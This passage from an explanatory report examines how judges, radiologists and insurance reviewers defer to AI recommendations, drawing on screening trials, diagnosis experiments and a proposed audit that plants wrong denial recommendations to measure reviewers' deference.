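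Eight judges are too few to settle the matter, but their first reaction is worrying because a judge could hold a hypothetical conviction against a real defendant. One judge suggested that if the recommendation depended heavily on an old missed hearing, the judge could ask the lawyers in court what had happened. An explanation may be more useful when it points a judge to a fact she can check than when it describes a hypothetical defendant.

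### Sending people the right cases

Software can also direct people's time to the cases where they are most likely to help. The strongest test is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which randomized 105,934 women. AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. In earlier results from the trial, this approach cut radiologists' workload by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29% without increasing false alarms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

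The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings and so indicate what screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with the usual two readers, so screening with AI met the trial's standard for being no worse.

An insurer can also use software to sort easy cases from hard ones. But cancer screening programs can discover some of their misses when patients are diagnosed between screenings, and insurers have no equivalent way to find theirs. An insurer would need independent physicians to check a random sample of its decisions, including those the software classified as easy.

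Sorting also works only if the reviewer has some evidence of her own. In the model by Amin and colleagues, a person who combined her own evidence with the machine's perfectly would always improve the decision, however good the machine became, but real reviewers don't combine evidence perfectly.

### Training, targets and time

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with optional advice from a language model. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those given advice containing errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

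Claims about training should be read carefully for the same reason. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university's announcement of a talk, credits AI training with a 27.5-point gain in diagnostic accuracy. But *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration of what appears to be the same trial, specifies at least ten hours of training for every doctor. The trial compared trained doctors with and without ChatGPT, so it measured the value of having the tool rather than the effect of training.

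Some training is still necessary. Mello and colleagues found that some of the Stanford staff who prepare insurance requests understood very little about how generative AI works or where it fails. The flight simulator experiments suggest that training should cover specific kinds of error.

The evidence on time pressure is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that wrong AI advice led participants into error in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The researchers caution that they may have had too few such errors to detect a change in frequency.

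No experiment seems to have tested what happens when an insurer relaxes a reviewer's target. For coordinators with targets like naviHealth's, relaxing them could matter more than any change to the screen. Giving reviewers more time for each request would require more reviewers. A reviewer who handles 40 requests in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. With 16 minutes for each, she would handle 30, and the insurer would need a third more reviewers.

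### Reviewing without the machine's summary

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest to using AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the more complex ones without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. The reviewer would then have no AI output to anchor on and would have to open the patient's chart. They accept that this restriction would save less time but don't estimate how much.

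Reviewing a case without a summary might take roughly six to ten minutes longer, judging by the time UnitedHealthcare's evidence-finding tool saved per review. If a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour, each review would cost $15 to $25 more. If 10 million of the roughly 50 million prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage each year were complex enough to qualify, the extra work would take between 1 million and 1.7 million hours, or about 550 to 950 full-time reviewers across the industry.

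Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more errors the reviewers catch. If reviewers who read without a summary corrected 10 more wrong denials in every 1,000 reviews, each additional correction would cost at most $2,500. That is worth paying when the denial is for a $16,000 nursing-home stay but not for a $200 test, so it makes sense to limit the proposal to complex requests.

Under the proposal, software would still classify requests as straightforward or not, so the selection problem would remain. A tired reviewer with a 300-page chart may also miss a page that a summary would have covered. An insurer could instead have her record a provisional answer from the chart and then open the summary. This would take at least as long, but the summary could alert her to something she had overlooked without shaping her first impression. Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing the two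 methods with current practice.

### An audit with planted errors

Insurers and courts already have figures on how people use their tools, but each is misleading on its own.

- **Override rates** don't show whether the overrides were correct. The German radiologists rejected 52% of their alerts, which could reflect good judgment or missed cancers. A reviewer who rarely overrides an accurate tool may be doing her job well.
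- **Review times** can expose a decision that was too quick to involve any reading, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds. But a long review may only mean that the case was hard or that the chart stayed open during lunch.
- **Overturn rates** cover only the denials that people appeal, and a reversal may depend on new records.

An audit can measure deference directly by planting known errors. An insurer could take, say, 200 closed requests for care that independent physicians agreed was necessary after reading the full charts. It would attach a recommendation to deny each one and mix them in with ordinary work. Because the requests are closed, the audit wouldn't affect any patient's care.

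Suppose the reviewers accept 140 of the 200 wrong recommendations, or 70% (95% interval about 64% to 76%). Some of those charts may be confusing enough to mislead reviewers even without a recommendation. The insurer therefore gives the same charts, without recommendations, to a matched group of reviewers, who wrongly deny 40%. The advice accounts for the difference of about 30 points (95% interval 21 to 39). Without it, 60% of the decisions would have been correct, and the advice made a net half of those wrong.

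These intervals assume that every decision is independent, so they are too narrow if a few reviewers make all the decisions. If ten reviewers handle 20 planted cases each and the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer is 0.1, the interval around 70% widens to about 59% to 81%. Adding reviewers would narrow it more than giving the same reviewers extra cases.

The audit also needs to include correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Suppose the reviewers wrongly reverse 10% of correct denials. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommended denials, 100 of them wrong, they would catch 30 errors but wrongly approve 90 claims. Even if review cost nothing, it would be worthwhile only if a wrong denial were more than three times as bad as a wrong approval. If the reviewers caught 60% of the errors, as the group without recommendations did, a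 wrong denial would have to be only more than 1.5 times as bad.

Audits that plant errors among reviewers' cases may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice. The planted cases are ones on which independent physicians agree, so they are probably clearer than the cases software really gets wrong. Reviewers who know about the audit will also check more carefully, which distorts the measurement but could improve review if the audits continue.

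A court could test judges with hypothetical files, since it can't plant a false score in a real defendant's file. In one, for example, the score might count a missed hearing that the court record doesn't show. This would test whether judges notice an error they can check, but not whether they recognize when a correctly calculated score is a bad forecast.

### How a trial can change what it measures

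If Raji and Liu are right that judges follow advice more readily when they see it more often, an experiment that shows it in only some cases will understate its effect. Suppose a judge who almost never sees advice follows it in 20% of the cases where she and the tool disagree, and that this rate rises by 4 percentage points for every 10% of her cases that come with advice. She would then follow it in 40% of disagreements if she saw it in half of her cases, and in 60% if she saw it in all of them.

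Suppose that the tool would detain 25 of every 100 defendants whom she would release, and that she and the tool otherwise agree. If researchers ran a trial that showed her the advice in half of her cases, they would find that it raises detention by 10 points (40% of 25). In routine use, the increase would be 15 points (60% of 25). Researchers could avoid this underestimate by giving some judges the advice in every case and others in none, but they would need many judges because judges differ so much.

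A trial that shows a judge only half of the warnings will instead overstate their effect if she tires of warnings and starts to ignore them as they become more frequent. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate different trial designs, and the estimated effect for some groups of defendants changed as much as tenfold. The simulated judges behaved as the models assumed, so this shows how sensitive a trial could be to its design rather than how real judges respond.

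The machine's record during the trial also affects how well reviewers catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first 10, which established its credibility, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A tool that made an obvious mistake on the second case might have misled them less.

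The choice of participants also affects whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fit their work. Results from online workers may therefore exaggerate how much judges and insurance reviewers defer, unless those professionals are also rushing through cases.

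Instructions can also lead people to defer. One judge interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues said the court had been asked to follow the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations because researchers were studying how well they worked. The judge often followed them even when they seemed to demand too much of the defendant. An evaluation under those conditions can show what happens when judges comply, but not how often they would defer if nobody had asked them to.
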